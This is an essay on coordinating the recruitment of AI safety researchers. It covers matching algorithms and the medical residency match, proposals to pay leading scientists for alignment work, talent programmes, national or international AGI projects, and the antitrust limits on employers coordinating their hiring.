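Fellowships can suffer from two problems that economists call unravelling and congestion. Unravelling can occur when a programme that fears losing a good applicant makes an early offer that expires in two days. Congestion can occur when a programme gives people a fortnight to answer and is still filling places after its rivals have finished.

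Fellowships also duplicate work when they screen the same applicants separately. If 2,000 people each apply to five fellowships, and a first look at an application takes ten minutes, staff spend about 1,670 hours on first looks. One shared first look per person would take about 333 hours. Sharing would save nothing if each person applied to only one fellowship.

#### The algorithm with three candidates

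The hospitals solved the problem by having students and hospitals rank each other and letting a central office work out the matches. The mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described the general method, deferred acceptance, in 1962. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen each want a fellowship, and three programmes, North, South and West, have one place each.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
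|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | North | South | West |
| Ben | North | South | West |
| Chen | South | North | West |
| North | Chen | Ana | Ben |
| South | Ana | Ben | Chen |
| West | Ana | Chen | Ben |

Each candidate applies to their first choice. A programme provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the others, who then apply to the next programme on their lists. A programme can drop the person it was keeping if someone it ranks higher applies.

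| Step | Who applies | What the programme does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana and Ben to North, Chen to South | North keeps Ana and rejects Ben; South keeps Chen |
| 2 | Ben to South | South keeps Ben and drops Chen |
| 3 | Chen to North | North keeps Chen and drops Ana |
| 4 | Ana to South | South keeps Ana and drops Ben |
| 5 | Ben to West | West keeps Ben |

Nobody is left to apply, so the places become final. Chen goes to North, Ana to South and Ben to West.

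This result is stable, which means that no candidate and programme would both prefer each other to their current matches. Ana would rather be at North, Chen at South, and Ben at either, but North prefers its own fellow, Chen, and South prefers its own, Ana. Ana and Chen would both be happier if they swapped. But South would then prefer Ben to Chen, and Ben would prefer South to West, so South and Ben would have good reason to make a private deal.

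Now suppose there is no joint round and West offers Ana a place early, with two days to answer. She doesn't know whether North or South will want her, so she accepts. North later takes Chen, and South takes Ben. Ana and South would have preferred each other to the matches they got.

Candidates in a joint round have no reason to lie about their preferences, since applying first to a programme that rejects them doesn't hurt their chances at the next one. Programmes can sometimes gain by misreporting their own preferences, but this is hard without knowing everyone else's rankings.

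The algorithm can't create a fourth place. If Dana also applies, one of the four will go without, however the office runs the match. Game theorists have proved a stronger result for markets in which everyone ranks their options without ties: all stable outcomes fill the same number of places at each programme and leave out the same candidates. They call it the rural hospitals theorem, because rural hospitals with empty posts had hoped that a different algorithm would send them more doctors. A joint round for safety fellowships would likewise have only as many places as the mentors could supervise.

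#### What happened in medicine

The hospitals' match stopped the rush to make early offers, and nearly everyone joined although it was voluntary. In 1998 its organisers changed the algorithm so that applicants, rather than hospitals, make the proposals. Tests on past data suggested that this would change the result for only about one applicant in a thousand. The match hasn't removed the shortage of posts. In 2025 about 52,000 people registered for some 43,000 posts. The number of posts depends largely on public funding, which Congress capped for most hospitals in 1997.

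Gastroenterology gave up its fellowship match in the late 1990s and went back to one in 2006. In between, hospitals made offers earlier and at different times. Muriel Niederle and Alvin Roth found that hospitals also became more likely to hire doctors they had trained themselves. This is the best evidence that a match can widen a search, because the specialty and the work stayed much the same while the hiring system changed. It suggests that hurried hiring in AI may favour people the employer already knows.

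Fellowships resemble medical training more than lab jobs do. They start on fixed dates and pay everyone in a cohort about the same. MATS already has applicants and mentors rank each other within its own programme, so two or three fellowships with similar dates could try a joint ranking without designing much that is new. A lab hires throughout the year and negotiates pay with each person. It would have little reason to delay an offer until a national matching day, and its rivals could hire the candidate while it waited.

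The proposal for effective altruist organisations leaves more to the organisers' judgment than the hospitals' match does. If the organisers choose the "best fit" without following candidates' rankings, someone who gets their fourth choice may turn it down and apply elsewhere.

### Could someone recruit the world's best scientists for safety research?

In *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, Colbourn (2023) proposes recruiting people who would never have applied. A panel of leading alignment researchers would choose a "dream team", perhaps including winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and offer each of them about $5 million to work on alignment for a year. The fellowship could begin with a two-week retreat, so that both sides could see whether the person was interested before committing to more.

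Much of the discussion has been about Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles. In 2022 a forum user called P. drafted an email asking Tao to consider alignment and invited objections before sending it. One reader found the draft pushy. Another pointed out that every clumsy approach makes the next one less likely to succeed, and recommended going through people Tao already listened to. P. held back after hearing that someone with a much better chance would try. Agreeing on who should ask is a modest but useful kind of coordination, since it takes almost no effort.

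Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about alignment, has objected to the plan itself. He doubts that people who excel in fields with quick, clear feedback would do as well in one where experts disagree about what counts as progress. He also thinks funders couldn't tell whether the work was good, and he reported advice that people of Tao's standing won't work on problems that don't interest them, whatever the pay. Colbourn replies that nobody has made a serious offer and that the only way to find out is to try.

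The known cases partly support both of them. Huawei recruited four Fields medallists, but they kept working in areas close to their earlier research. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson did change fields. Readers of his blog asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment, and Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made him an offer. Aaronson already knew the subject and many of the people in it, and had said he would want a well-defined technical problem. His move is better evidence for a personal approach from a colleague with a suitable problem than for enormous fees.

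Colbourn approached people and organisations who could have run a pilot, but none took it on. He thinks they were probably worried that a brilliant newcomer might decide that building powerful AI was more exciting than making it safe, or might produce impressive papers that missed the point. By 2024 Colbourn thought a campaign to pause AI was a better use of time. Arkose, a nonprofit that approaches experienced researchers and engineers, got very little feedback from funders and guessed that the funders might fear putting off the people it approached.

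The price is also hard to defend. At MATS's summer 2027 rates, $5 million would cover stipends and computing for about 115 fellows. But those fellows would need mentors, and a senior scientist who learned the field could become one. So the scheme would be most useful if it chose people for their ability to supervise others and paid them to stay longer than a year.

#### Bringing scientists home to China

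China has tried recruiting scientists centrally on a much larger scale. Its Young Thousand Talents programme, which began in 2010, offered a personal bonus and research money to scientists under 40 working abroad if they returned full-time. In a 2023 evaluation in Science, Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang found that the recruits were very good scientists, but as a group they fell short of the top level in their earlier research. Those who turned the offer down tended to have stronger records.

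After returning, the recruits published more than comparable scientists who stayed abroad. Most of the gain was in papers on which they were the last author, usually the position of the laboratory's head. Young researchers who had worked in someone else's laboratory abroad could run their own in China. Shi, Liu and Wang attribute the gain to larger teams and better funding.

The programme covered many sciences, so its results may not carry over to AI, and a scientist's move from Boston to Shanghai benefits China but not the world. Still, the results suggest that a central recruiter with money can attract very good people, that the best are harder to move, and that the resources scientists get after moving matter as much as the offer. For an AI researcher, those resources would include a large supply of chips.

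### A national or international project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would take charge of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the work people do. Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* compares this with the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. In that case, officials acted only once most of the relevant scientists believed a bomb was possible. Aschenbrenner also expected a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location. *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029* turned that forecast into a prediction market question.

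That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its first recommendation. Tong's *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* reports that the commission stressed partnerships with companies but gave no specific investment strategy. Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* criticizes the commission for barely explaining an idea that could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

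Later writers have added some detail. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) examines how such a project could work and fail, drawing on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including researchers at the labs and former intelligence staff. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer the Apollo programme as a model because it involved far more of society. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get*, estimate that a national project could bring forward the growth in training computing by about two years. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) argues that private companies alone may be unable to protect very powerful models from foreign governments.

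These are mostly arguments about money, chips and security rather than about finding people. A project that moved 300 researchers from the labs to a secure site would add no researchers, and it might not get all 300. If they resembled the American conference authors described earlier, about 200 would have foreign first degrees, and many of these people might have trouble getting a security clearance.

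A merger could also reduce the number of people who learn to lead large training runs. In the earlier example, ten labs with two runs each gave 60 people a year this experience. A single project with five larger runs would give it to only 15. The single project would waste less computing on duplicated work, but would depend more on the people it already had.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that the United States lead a project with allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, and hold 52% of the votes. Forethought calls these specifics very uncertain. Sharing control could help with recruitment. Researchers from other countries may not want to help one government dominate the world, and some Americans may be reluctant to work for a purely national project or accept its security rules. Allied governments could also threaten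 to ban their citizens from working on a purely American project. No one has asked researchers which kind of project they would join.

European proposals pay more attention to hiring. The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries run together, calls for leaders who can attract excellent researchers quickly and puts the project's cost at €30–35 billion over three years. According to SwissCore's *CERN for AI aims to boost EU competitiveness*, the plan would bring researchers together in a few hubs with plenty of computing power. A later blueprint, the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, combines permanent teams with programme directors who would fund outside researchers, so people could take part without leaving their universities. The plan would also give more of the AI researchers educated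 in Europe a reason to stay.

#### How the United States found its wartime scientists

In 1940, before the United States entered the Second World War, its government set up the National Roster of Scientific and Specialized Personnel. The Roster sent questionnaires to members of professional societies, put the answers on punched cards and eventually covered hundreds of thousands of people. An agency looking for a chemist who could read Japanese, for example, could ask for every matching card.

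The most important laboratories recruited their first scientists personally instead. When the Radiation Laboratory opened at MIT in late 1940 to develop radar, the physicist Ernest Lawrence helped recruit its staff from people he knew, many of them young nuclear physicists. Robert Oppenheimer travelled between universities to persuade people to join the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. A card could record a physicist's experience with cyclotrons but not whether he was good in a crisis, and someone still had to persuade him to move to a desert without being told why.

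Personal contact worked well partly because American physics was small enough that a few senior people knew most of the active researchers or their teachers. NeurIPS alone had more than 25,000 authors in 2025, so an AI project that relied on its leaders' contacts would miss more people than Lawrence did. But it wouldn't need to send out questionnaires, since papers, code and career profiles are already online. A modern roster would be most useful for information that isn't public, such as how someone did in a fellowship or whether they would consider government work.

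### Objections and replies

Employers have different needs, which is a good reason for each to make its own final decision. Two fellowships as similar as MATS and Astra may want different people, and a lab that needs someone to speed up code has little use for a general score. Employers often cite these differences as an objection to shared hiring, but the objection is weaker for the first stage, where many of them ask about the same experience and skills. It also doesn't count against a joint matching round, because every programme makes its own ranking. The matching algorithm has more to work out when those rankings differ. If they were all identical, it would just let the top candidate choose first, then the second, and so on.

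A shared screen can spread one assessor's mistakes to every employer. In the earlier example of five labs and 1,000 applicants, the labs found about half of the 20 best people when they interviewed independently, but only three when they used a single shared score. Employers can avoid much of this by sharing candidates' work and each judging it themselves. They can also let people apply directly, whatever the database shows. Before relying on a shared screen, programmes could run it alongside their normal process for one round and count how many of the people they accepted would have failed it. A damaging comment from one mentor is harder to deal with, so candidates need to be able to see and challenge what others write about them.

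Public bodies tend to hire slowly, and a large central project might take months to approve each researcher. Forethought lists bureaucracy among the main drawbacks of an international project. It suggests contracting the work out to one or more existing labs, which would keep their own recruiters and salaries. The Manhattan Project did something similar at Los Alamos, where the University of California employed the scientists. The European blueprint recommends a legal form called a joint undertaking, partly to avoid the hiring restrictions that have hampered other European institutions. Contracting out makes hiring faster, but it leaves the labs in charge of much of the recruitment the project was supposed to coordinate.

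Coordinated recruitment seems largely unnecessary for the labs' own posts. Their high pay has already attracted mathematicians, economists and physicists without any central plan, and students can see what AI researchers earn. But a testing institute with civil-service salaries can't compete on pay, and high pay doesn't help an able person whom no employer has noticed. Coordination has a better case in safety groups and government, where money is tighter and a social shortage is more plausible, than at the leading companies.

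### What employers may not agree on

American competition law limits how far rival employers can coordinate. In September 2010 the Department of Justice sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar because pairs of them had agreed not to cold-call each other's staff. Apple and Google, for example, had each told their recruiters not to cold-call the other's employees. The companies settled at once. The department argued that cold calls are an important way of reaching skilled people who aren't looking for a job, so the agreements deprived employees of information and a chance of better pay.

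The settlement banned such agreements for five years, except where a company reasonably needed one for a legitimate purpose such as a joint project. About 64,000 employees then brought a class action against the same companies and Lucasfilm, a film company. The defendants paid a total of $435 million to settle it, or about $6,800 per employee before legal fees.

The case doesn't rule out a common application form or a list of rejected candidates who have agreed to be listed. Both help people reach more employers, whereas the companies' promises made that harder. The danger grows if employers use the same system to compare salaries or to decide who may approach whom. A joint match falls in between, because each candidate gets only one offer and can't use a second to bargain. In 2002 a group of young doctors sued over the hospitals' match, arguing that it held down their pay. Congress passed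 a law protecting the match in 2004, and their suit failed, but that law would not protect AI fellowships. Niederle and Roth compared medical specialties with and without a match and found no sign that matches lowered pay.

The same limit applies to agreements meant to help the public. The leading labs could, for example, promise one another not to hire professors whose doctoral students are partway through a project, or not to recruit staff from government testing institutes. Either promise might do some good, but it would also deprive those professors or staff of job offers, and American courts could treat it much like the promises of 2010. A government that wants to keep its evaluators can set a waiting period in its own contracts or by law, without any agreement among the labs.
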